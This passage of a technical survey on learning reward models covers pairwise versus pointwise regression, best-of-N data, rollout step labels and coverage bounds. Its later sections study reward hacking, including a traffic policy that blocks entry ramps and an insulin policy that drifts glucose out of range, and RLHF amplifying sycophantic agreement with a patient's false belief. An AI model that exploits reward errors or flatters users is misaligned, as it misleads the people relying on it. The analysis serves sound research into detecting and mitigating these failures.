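for n comparisons. This is also derived here, with an exact constant. With d = 100, an error of 0.05 takes at least 1,000 comparisons. One-sided comparisons are less informative still. The information in a comparison about the difference is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the first answer wins, and this falls from 0.25 for equal answers to 0.02 when the scores differ by 4.

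Reducing ratings to comparisons loses information. If the ratings have Gaussian noise, recording only which of two answers was rated higher keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the difference between their true scores when those scores are nearly equal, and less when they are further apart.

### Fitting scores or score differences

There is another way to use pairs when the company has numerical ratings, which is to fit the size of the difference between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare this method with ordinary regression on the ratings. Their data consist of n_x prompts with n_a rated answers each, so n = n_x·n_a. They assume that

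f*(x, a) = h(x, a) + b(x)

where h belongs to a known class and b(x) can be anything. For example, experts may be generous about all answers to easy questions. Regression on differences removes b(x), because it fits only differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. Before measuring error, Lee and colleagues subtract each prompt's average score from both the true and the fitted scores. An error in b(x) therefore costs nothing, unlike in excess risk.

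Their first theorem covers a class of M functions with values between −f_max and f_max, and ratings between −y_max and y_max. Let γ be the smallest mean squared distance between f* and any function in the class. With probability at least 1 − α, the error of regression on ratings is at most

2γ + [(22f_max² + 4f_max·y_max)/n_x + 18σ²/n] · log(M/α)

and the error of regression on differences is at most

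(8/3) · [7f_max²/n_x + (12σ² + 8f_max·y_max)/n] · log(2M/α)

The table gives both bounds for 100,000 ratings, computed with the theorem's exact constants and f_max = 1, y_max = 5, σ² = 1, M = 1,000 and α = 0.05.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Regression on ratings, if γ = 0 | Regression on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.043 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

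Both bounds get worse when the same number of ratings covers fewer prompts, because rating a hundredth answer to one prompt adds little information about other prompts. Using differences removes γ and averages the y_max term over all n ratings instead of over prompts. But these are upper bounds, so a method with a smaller bound in the table isn't necessarily better.

For linear functions, the comparison depends on the features. Omitting constants and logarithms, regression on ratings has an error of at most

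σ²d/n + y_max²α₀²d/n²

if γ = 0, and further terms appear if γ is positive. One of these shrinks only with the number of prompts, and γ itself doesn't shrink at all. For regression on differences, the bound is

σ²d_C/n + y_max²α_C²d_C/n²

whatever b(x) is. Here d_C is the number of feature directions that vary between answers to the same prompt, and is at most d. The quantities α₀ and α_C measure how strongly a single observation can influence the fit. Either can be much larger than the other, so neither method always has the better bound. Both theorems also require a minimum number of prompts.

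Lee and colleagues give an example in which regression on ratings picks the wrong answer. Suppose answer A is one point better than answer B, on a scale from 0 to 8, for each of two equally common prompts. Every answer to the first prompt gets 6 extra points because the question is easy. A makes up a quarter of the answers to the first prompt and three quarters of those to the second. Its average rating is 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.5, while B's is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 0 = 4.5.

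Suppose the class contains only two functions. One gives A a 1 and B a 0 for both prompts, which is the correct difference, and the other gives A a 2.5 and B a 4.5. The second has a mean squared error of 6.75, against 18 for the first, so the probability that regression on ratings selects it and recommends B approaches 1 as the number of prompts in the data grows. Regression on differences avoids this mistake with probability at least 1 − (5/8)^(n_x), provided each prompt has at least two rated answers. The example depends on a class that cannot represent the extra 6 points. Regression on ratings could learn them if the company included a feature for how easy the question is.

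In the opposite case, there is no b(x), and the level of the ratings is informative. Suppose plain answers score w, detailed ones score 2w, and only 1% of answers are detailed. Every rating of a plain answer helps to estimate w, but a pair helps only if it contains one answer of each kind, which happens for about 2% of random pairs.

Lee and colleagues saw both effects in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers per prompt. They measured regret, the average true score lost by choosing the answer that the fitted function ranks highest instead of the best one. They made the most informative comparisons rare by giving one kind of answer a probability of 2%. Regression on ratings had 0.004 less regret than regression on differences when b(x) was zero, but 0.019 more when the root mean square of b(x) was 0.5, and 0.25 more when it was 2. A mixture of the two losses chosen by cross-validation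 did nearly as well as the better method, except when the rare kind of answer never appeared in the data.

A larger experiment used 1,000 prompts with 1,000 responses each from a small Llama model. Three existing reward models supplied the ratings, so the results are weak evidence about human raters. With 64 or more rated responses per training prompt, regression on differences had lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 responses, the reductions were 10%, 13% and 24%. In a third experiment, the learned scores guided a search for solutions to maths problems. A pairwise method solved 16 of 100 problems against 15 with one type of model, and 13 against 10 with another, but these differences are too small to be strong evidence that the pairwise method is better.

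### A lower bound when the class is wrong

Regression on differences avoids γ only because h belongs to the class. Without that assumption, Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method. It applies to regret instead of squared error. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, and the rarer one makes up a fraction 1/C of the data. For any method, some problem has an expected regret of at least

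(1/48) · [√(Cγ) + y_max · √(C·log₂M/n)]

The theorem, whose constants are exact, requires C ≥ 2, n ≥ C·log₂M and γ ≤ y_max²/(32C). Ratings now lie between 0 and y_max.

In the proof, the common answer always has an average score of y_max/2, and a hidden sign for each prompt determines whether the rare answer is slightly better or slightly worse. The class can represent the signs for one group of log₂M prompts but not for a second group. A weighted form of Assouad's lemma adds up the errors from wrong signs, weighting each by the probability of its prompt times the gap between the two answers, so the two groups can have different gaps.

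In the first group, the gap shrinks as 1/√n, so n ratings are never enough to determine the signs reliably. In the second group, the gap stays fixed but the number of prompts grows with n, so each prompt remains too rare to learn about. For any method, there is at least one choice of signs for which its regret is at least a quarter of the largest possible regret.

With C = 10, γ = 0.05 and y_max = 5, the first term of the theorem is 0.015 points. The last line of the proof before rounding has a much better constant, which raises the term to 0.125 points. The worst problem changes with n, as it did for smooth functions, so the term doesn't fall as n grows. The factor C arises because errors on rare answers add little to γ but can still determine which answer the method chooses.

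### How the choice of comparisons affects the target

A company that collects comparisons also decides which answers to compare. Suppose chosen answers come from a distribution p₊ and rejected answers from p₋, independently of each other once the prompt is fixed. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model then holds exactly, with the score

r(x, a) = log(p₊(a | x)/p₋(a | x))

If one answer makes up 30% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones, its score is log 3 ≈ 1.10. If the company takes rejected answers from a different source and this answer makes up only 3% of them, the score rises to log 10 ≈ 2.30, although the answer's quality hasn't changed.

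The Bradley–Terry model may fail if chosen and rejected answers depend on each other, for example when one is an edited version of the other. Training then approaches the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest KL divergence from the true preference probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, the fitted scores approached those of this closest model as the number of comparisons grew. But with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by 0.066 on average, compared with 0.028 when the Bradley–Terry model held.

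A common way to collect comparisons is to generate N answers, take the best as the chosen one, and pair it with a weaker one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such data. Let F(x, a) be the share of generated answers to prompt x whose true score is no higher than that of a. If the rejected answer is an independent draw from the same generator and no single answer is common, their formula simplifies to

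r(x, a) = (N − 1) · log F(x, a) + c(x)

for some unidentified c(x). The reward model therefore learns the right ranking for each prompt, but its scores depend only on an answer's percentile and on N. The gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and the median answer is (N − 1) × log(0.9/0.5), which is 0.59 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16. It is the same whether experts would give the two answers 4.6 and 4.4 or 4.6 and 2.0. In the terms used for proxies, this is a monotone conversion that differs from prompt to prompt, so the company cannot undo it with a single curve.

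In practice, developers usually take the rejected answer from the same N candidates, at random or by choosing the worst. The chosen answer then always has the higher true score, so the loss keeps falling as the fitted gaps grow, and no finite target exists unless something limits the scores. With bounded scores, the learned gaps approach those of the independent version as N increases.

### Margin and connectivity

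The choice of comparisons also affects how many the company needs. Both papers by Pukdee and colleagues describe this effect using margin and connectivity. The margin of two answers is the gap between their target scores, and a larger margin means it takes a larger estimation error to flip the ranking. Connectivity is the smallest ratio, over any two functions in the class, of their mean squared disagreement on training pairs to their mean squared disagreement on test pairs. If it is low, two functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons but differ where the company will use them, which is a form of poor coverage.

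For every k > 0, their theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

P(margin ≥ k) − D · (complexity)/(k² · connectivity)

where the complexity term falls as the number of comparisons grows and D is an unspecified constant. The theorem comes without a matching lower bound, so it does not give the number of comparisons that every method needs.

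As N grows in best-of-N data, margins grow in proportion, but connectivity falls because the best answer appears in nearly every comparison, leaving few comparisons between middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a simulation, N = 2 did worse than larger values when there were few comparisons, but it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points when there were 131,072.

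On prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2. The first setup used a quarter as many labels but twice as many generated answers. Small N never became more accurate than large N on this dataset, possibly because the test pairs didn't cover the answers evenly.

Connectivity also varies between existing datasets. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback.

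| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasise safety had large margins but low connectivity to the test data, and gave the lowest accuracy. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity, particularly since UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test prompts.

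### Step labels from Monte Carlo rollouts

Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The true label is an expert's judgement of whether the step is correct, and these judgements are expensive. Monte Carlo rollouts provide a much cheaper proxy. A language model, called the completer, continues the solution several times from that step. The usual rule labels the step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer.

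*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a dataset that applies this rule to problems with images, using 16 continuations per step. If each continuation succeeds with probability s, the step gets a positive label with probability 1 − (1 − s)^16. The table shows rounded values of this probability for different numbers of continuations.

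| Success rate s | 4 continuations | 16 continuations | 64 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.20 | 59% | 97% | 100% |

Running more continuations reduces the randomness of the labels but makes the rule more lenient. In the limit, every step from which the completer can succeed gets a positive label, even if the step is wrong.

Several papers trace label errors to the completer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that a completer can repair a wrong step and still reach the right answer. According to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), the labels depend heavily on which model generates the continuations, and they overestimate steps when that model reflects on its work and corrects itself. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most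 misjudged steps to the completer's limitations. A weak completer may also fail after a correct step on a hard problem, which makes the label too low.

To analyse the noise, Li and colleagues assume that each correct label flips independently with the same probability η. They acknowledge that real noise varies from step to step. Let q be the probability that a step is correct, given its features φ. At the ideal weights, the expected squared size of the training gradient is q(1 − q)‖φ‖² with clean labels and

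[(1 − 4η) · q(1 − q) + η] · ‖φ‖²

with flipped ones. For q = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the factor in front of ‖φ‖² rises from 0.09 to 0.154. Li and colleagues treat the first part as signal and the second as noise, and conclude that noisy gradients limit training more than a shortage of data does.

Symmetric flips also shift the average label from q to (1 − 2η)q + η, which in the example is from 0.90 to 0.82. This does little harm, because probabilities above 1/2 stay above 1/2 and the company could correct for a known η, as with the randomly reversed verdicts earlier. Systematic errors can do more harm. Suppose 90% of steps are correct and always get a positive label, 5% are fatal mistakes with negative labels, and 5% are slips that the completer repairs one time in five. With 16 continuations, 97% of the slips get a positive label, so 4.9% of all labels are wrong.

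If these errors were independent and symmetric, a model with unlimited labels would have a squared error of 0.049² = 0.0024 and would still classify every step correctly. But because they all fall on the slips, a model that can recognise slips learns to score them 0.97 when the true score is 0. Its squared error is 0.05 × 0.97² = 0.047, which is 20 times as large, and it classifies every slip as correct. Both results are derived here with exact constants, then rounded. The company therefore can't judge how much harm the wrong labels will do from their share alone.

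### Selecting the most useful solutions

Li and colleagues use their analysis to choose training data. They argue that a positive label is less reliable if few of the 16 continuations succeeded, and that a solution is more informative if it has both positive and negative steps. If p is the share of positive steps and R is the average success rate over those steps, they rank solutions by

(p(1 − p) + 0.05) · R

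They trained two pretrained models on different shares of the data and tested them against human step labels. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Random 5% | 63.3 | 53.5 |
| Selected 5% | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Random 10% | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Selected 10% | 65.5 | 64.6 |
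| Random 25% | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| Selected 25% | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| All 565,096 solutions | 65.1 | 65.6 |

Training on a selected tenth of the data matched training on the full dataset for one model, and a selected quarter did so for the other. This reduces training time but not labelling, because the ranking uses the rollouts for every solution. *Athena* (2025) also reports good results from a small set of step labels, chosen because a weak and a strong completer agree on them.

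The selection rule cannot remove all systematic errors. Li and colleagues treat a step as reliable if the completer often succeeds from it, so a mistake that the completer nearly always repairs counts as reliable. With InternVL and 25% of the data, selecting by R alone scored 62.8, slightly below random selection. Raising the threshold for a positive label doesn't solve the problem either. On the full dataset, requiring at least three successes instead of one reduced InternVL's score from 65.1 to 63.0, probably because the stricter rule mislabels correct steps on hard problems.

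Mismatch may also help explain why the scores level off. Li and colleagues explain the plateau with a bound in which the data and optimisation terms are already very small. If so, neither term can explain why scores remain near 65 out of 100. Some of the remaining error could come from the difference between rollout labels and human judgement, and some from the limits of the pretrained models. Their experiments don't separate these two sources.

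Which label counts as the true one depends on how the company will use the score. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained on rollout labels, a language model's judgements and human labels. Rollout labels gave the best results for choosing among eight complete solutions, and human labels gave the worst. On ProcessBench, a test of finding mistaken steps, human labels did better than rollout labels. A plausible reason is that rollouts estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer, which is closer to the aim of choosing a solution than to that of finding a mistaken step.

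### Why pretrained networks have no fixed d or β

The earlier benchmarks depend on a number of features d or a smoothness β, and neither is obvious for a pretrained network. If d were the number of parameters, about 8 billion for InternVL2.5-8B, the linear rate σ²d/n would require 160 billion ratings to reach ε = 0.05 with σ² = 1, ignoring constants. Yet that model got most of its improvement from a random 5% of the rollout data, or 28,000 solutions.

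Counting only the features that a frozen network passes to a linear scoring function gives a smaller d, but this number can also mislead. Lee and colleagues fitted 3,072 weights with as few as 1,600 ratings. Without any limit on the weights, the minimax risk is infinite when there are fewer ratings than weights. They instead added a penalty on large weights, which mostly suppresses directions in which the features vary little. If the variances along the different directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, a penalty of strength t leaves an effective dimension of

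λ₁/(λ₁ + t) + λ₂/(λ₂ + t) + …

Suppose, for illustration, that the i-th variance is 1/i². With 3,072 features, the standard formula gives an effective dimension of about 15 for t = 0.01 and about 153 for t = 0.0001. A company with more ratings can use a weaker penalty, so the effective dimension grows with n. The penalty also introduces a bias, which is small only if f* depends mainly on the directions that vary most.

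Smoothness is also a problem because it depends on how the distance between answers is measured. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg adds one character but could reduce an expert's rating from 5 to 1. A network may place the two answers far apart if pretraining made its features sensitive to doses, so f* can be smooth in one network's features and rough in another's. Fine-tuning changes the features again while the company is learning the score. Even if a learning curve revealed the exponent 2β/(2β + d), it would determine only the ratio d/β. Ten features with smoothness 5 give the same exponent as two features with smoothness 1.

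Li and colleagues' results show how much the pretrained network matters. Training on a random 5% of the data gave InternVL 86% of the improvement it got from the full dataset, but gave Qwen only 24%. The task and labelling rule were the same, and the models were similar in size. A value of d or β that depends only on the task could not predict both results, although with a single training run for each model, chance may have contributed to the difference.

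Researchers can instead measure how performance changes with the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model. A curve combining a square root and a logarithm fitted well at all three sizes. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve might be very different for a dataset with one comparison for each of 300,000 prompts.

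The minimax bounds still hold for the classes they describe. A bound for all Lipschitz functions of ten features covers functions that look nothing like expert opinion, and pretraining may already have made the relevant patterns easy to learn. But the company cannot guarantee that fewer labels will be enough unless it can describe a class that contains f* and that the network learns quickly. Otherwise, it has to estimate how many labels it needs from a learning curve on held-out expert ratings.

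## Does a small average error suffice when the score is maximised?

A learning curve measures the average error on answers like those in the held-out set. But companies use reward models to find high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the company's score is exactly right for all but one answer in 10,000, which it overrates by 10 points. Its mean squared error is 10²/10,000 = 0.01, well below the 0.05 the company wanted.

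Now suppose the company generates 10,000 answers to a patient's question and shows the patient the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them is overrated is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

True scores differ by at most 4 points, so an overrated answer always beats the others, even if an expert would give it a 1. The learning curve would probably not show the flaw, because 2,000 expert ratings of random answers miss it completely 82% of the time.

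### The coverage factor

Write P for the distribution of the training answers, Q for the distribution of the answers that the company ends up using, and e = f̂ − f* for the error of the score. Let v be the density of Q divided by the density of P, so v = 100 for an answer that selection makes a hundred times more common. The average overestimate on the selected answers is E_Q[e] = E_P[v·e], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

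|E_Q[e]| ≤ √(E_P[v²]) · √(E_P[e²]) = √(C·ε)

where ε is the excess risk on the training distribution and C = E_P[v²] is the coverage factor. C equals 1 if selection changes nothing, and it is infinite if Q contains answers that never occur under P. C − 1 is called the χ² (chi-squared) divergence of Q from P.

For the best of k samples, there is also a simple bound on the squared error. The chosen answer is one of the k candidates, so its squared error is at most the sum of all k squared errors, and each of these has an expected value of ε. Therefore

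expected squared error of the chosen answer ≤ k·ε

A result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) leads to the same factor. If no scores are tied, choosing the best of k answers multiplies an answer's probability by k·U^(k−1), where U is the share of answers that score no higher. This multiplier is at most k, and averaging its square gives C = k²/(2k − 1), or about k/2.

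The table applies both bounds to the score with one overrated answer in 10,000. The bounds are derived here with exact constants, and the entries are rounded.

| Candidates, k | Chance of an overrated answer | Squared error of the choice | Bound, k·ε | Average overestimate | Bound, √(C·ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5 | 10 | 0.95 | 2.2 |
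| 10,000 | 63% | 63 | 100 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

The squared error stays close to its bound until the search is large enough to find the flaw most of the time, so no factor smaller than k could hold for every score. If the company chooses the best of 16 answers and wants an error of 0.05 on its choices, the bound requires an error of about 0.003 on random answers. That raises the benchmark for the linear score with 100 features from 2,000 expert ratings to 32,000, omitting constants.

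The larger number is sufficient but often unnecessary. If the score is linear and the features are Gaussian with mean zero, selection makes answers extreme only in the direction of the fitted weights. The squared error then grows by a factor of at most the expected square of the largest of k standard Gaussian draws, which is about 15 for k = 10,000. This bound is also derived here. It does not extend to neural networks, because a network can be badly wrong about one unusual kind of answer and right about the rest.

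### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a formal account of reward hacking on the same inequality. It defines a proxy reward as reasonable if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, meaning the system's behaviour before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. But a policy that maximises average speed blocks the motorway's entry ramps, which keeps traffic on the motorway fast while other cars wait indefinitely.

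Their guarantee has a short proof. Standardise both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Subtracting ρ times the true reward from the proxy leaves a residual of variance 1 − ρ², as in the earlier calculation for rescaling under square loss. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average of this residual under a new policy is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), where χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. If G is the average gain in the proxy, rearranging gives

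gain in true reward ≥ [G − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]/ρ

with both gains in standard deviations. The theorem's constants are exact.

A positive right-hand side rules out reward hacking. The next table shows how high the correlation must be for the theorem to guarantee that the answer with the highest proxy score out of k is better on average than a random one. The values apply when proxy scores follow the same bell curve for every prompt, and are calculated with exact constants, then rounded.

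| k | Proxy gain, G | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 70.7 | 0.9985 |

These thresholds protect against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. If true and proxy scores were jointly Gaussian, the true gain would be ρ·G, which is positive for every k. The guarantee can also be too weak to use. For any ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the lower bound is never positive.

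The theorem suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty that is proportional to √χ² and weaker when the correlation is higher. Developers of language models usually penalise KL divergence instead, which is much less sensitive to outputs that the base policy rarely produces. For the best of k = 10,000 samples, the KL divergence is log k − (k − 1)/k ≈ 8.2, while χ² is about 5,000.

The choice of distributions that the penalty compares also matters. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to occupancy, the distribution of situations and actions that the policy encounters over time. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, occupancy is the distribution of answers.

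They tested the penalties in five environments. The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for that method. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
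| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was harmful in every environment. The large gain for glucose came from applying the penalty to occupancy instead of actions. A KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9 there, almost as good as χ². The clearest advantage of χ² over KL was in the tomato-watering grid, where a KL penalty on occupancy reached only 6.9. For the language model, the difference between χ² and KL was smaller than the variation between runs, and the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model. A penalty also limits what the policy can learn. In the pandemic simulator, training directly on the true reward reached −2.7, far above either penalised policy.

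### Optimising for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the worst case the objective. They allow the true reward to be any function that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the base policy, and look for the policy that does best against the least favourable one. The worst case has a formula, which gives

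gain in true reward ≥ ρ·G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²)

in the same standardised units, again with exact constants.

For the best of four samples and ρ = 0.8, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 from the earlier theorem. However, both bounds are positive exactly when G exceeds √((1 − ρ²)χ²), as squaring the two terms of the new bound shows. The correlations in the table of thresholds therefore stay the same, and the new bound helps by more accurately ranking the policies that are already safe.

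In the same five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, with competitive true rewards. Part of this advantage is expected, because the new method directly optimises the worst-case reward. A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the worst-case rewards used those features, but did less well when the evaluation added features absent from training.

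Some of the improvement came from better estimates of how much more often the new policy reaches each situation than the base policy does. Both methods train a second network to make these estimates. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier implementation updated this network too rarely, so its policies still entered situations that the base policy never reached. Training the network for longer also made the earlier method more robust.

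Both methods still require knowing ρ. Liu and colleagues tried several values of ρ and kept the one that gave the best worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is not yet a principled way to choose ρ. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose their penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a builder could not do in practice.

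### How optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement

Overrated answers can be common and ordinary. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer ones that agree with the user, the reward model learns to overrate agreement. Suppose a patient writes that antibiotics will cure their cold. The base model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the patient in the rest, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correction.

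Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(τ·r), where r is the learned reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger τ. If 20% of answers are agreeing ones, and r overrates them by 0.5 but otherwise scores all answers equally, their share rises to 40% at τ = 2 and 65% at τ = 4. If this overrating affects only 5% of prompts and the score is right otherwise, it adds 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.0025 to the mean squared error.

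Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when e^(τ·r) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for corrections. When τ is small, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough to predict whether agreement rises or falls. The change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base model's share of agreeing answers, so a model that almost never agrees has little bias to amplify.

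They then trace the reward gap to the labels. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds with which labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. A majority preference for agreement doesn't settle the sign. Suppose one correction competes with ten equally likely agreeing answers. Labellers prefer nine of these to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which contains a dangerous claim, only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are

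(9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10 ≈ −0.09

so corrections have the higher average reward. Weak optimisation makes agreement slightly less common, as this predicts. At τ = 1, however, training has almost eliminated the dangerous answer and raised the probability of the other nine, and the total share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 25%.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as predicted. The share of prompts might differ for answers that a model produces without being told to agree or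 disagree.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps agreement from increasing on prompts with a false belief. In the antibiotics example, this penalty is 0.5, equal to the reward gap. They did not test the penalty, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement. The detector would be another learned score that training could exploit.

They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the same person writes a prompt and labels the answers, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. If so, using separate labellers would reduce the bias, but nobody has shown this yet.

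### When reward errors help

So far, every error has been harmless or harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors make training faster. They study policy gradient, the family of methods that raises the probability of answers with above-average reward. In the simplest version of their setting, the logit of an answer, which determines its probability, grows at the rate

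(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the current average reward)

A mediocre answer that the model often gives can therefore grow much faster than an excellent answer that it rarely gives.

One of their simulations gives a reward of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. If the model initially gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.62. The best answer's logit then grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the gradient nearly vanishes, and progress stalls.

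If the proxy instead gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, only the best answer has an above-average reward, so its probability rises from the start. This error adds 0.2 × 1.8² = 0.65 to the mean squared error under the initial model. Good results therefore don't require a small average error either.

The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, very small learning steps and answers whose feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. All answers except the best one and a mediocre one have below-average rewards. When the best answer's initial probability π is small enough, training on the true reward takes time at least on the order of π^(−14/13) to escape the mediocre answer, while training on the flawed proxy takes time at most on the order of 1/π to get close to the best possible reward. The difference grows without limit as π falls. If the best and mediocre answers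 have similar features, however, training that favours one also favours the other, and the mediocre answer need not cause a delay.

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect policy gradient. This is compatible with the best-of-10,000 example because the guarantee covers only a limited amount of training, and the probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time. For example, if an answer has an initial probability of 1 in 10,000 and the largest error their reward scale allows, the theorem keeps the change in the policy below 0.05 in total variation up to time 0.5, but not at time 1, in their units and with feature vectors of length 1. A large search by sampling, by contrast, can find such an answer immediately.

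Two experiments tested whether the theory is useful in practice. In the first, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that ignores misrankings unlikely to attract probability. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

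In the second experiment, a small model was trained to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. A company therefore can't assume that scoring mediocre answers more strictly will help, and it first needs to know whether the model ever produces better ones.

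### Repairing a proxy with labels on optimised outputs

If optimisation concentrates on overrated outputs, the company can collect new labels where the optimised policy goes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, build a method on this idea. It keeps the proxy reward and learns a correction to add to it, much as the company earlier learned the difference between student and expert scores. Each round has three steps:

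1. Train a policy to maximise the current corrected reward.
2. Ask people to compare that policy's behaviour with the behaviour of a reference policy, which can be mediocre.
3. Fit the correction to all the comparisons collected so far.

The fit adds two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The first discourages corrections to pairs that the original proxy already ranks correctly. The second applies to pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly and discourages changes to the reward of the preferred behaviour, so the method tends to lower the reward of the other behaviour instead. This suits proxies that overestimate rewards. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so the method can also correct other kinds of error.

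Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total true reward lost over T rounds compared with the best policy. It assumes that the true reward of a whole sequence of actions is linear in d known features and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the dynamics of the environment are also known, the regret is at most of order

κ·d·√T

with constants, logarithms and the limits on the sizes of features and weights omitted. The average loss per round therefore falls as 1/√T. The factor κ reflects how little one-sided comparisons reveal, and is about 57 if total rewards can differ by 4.

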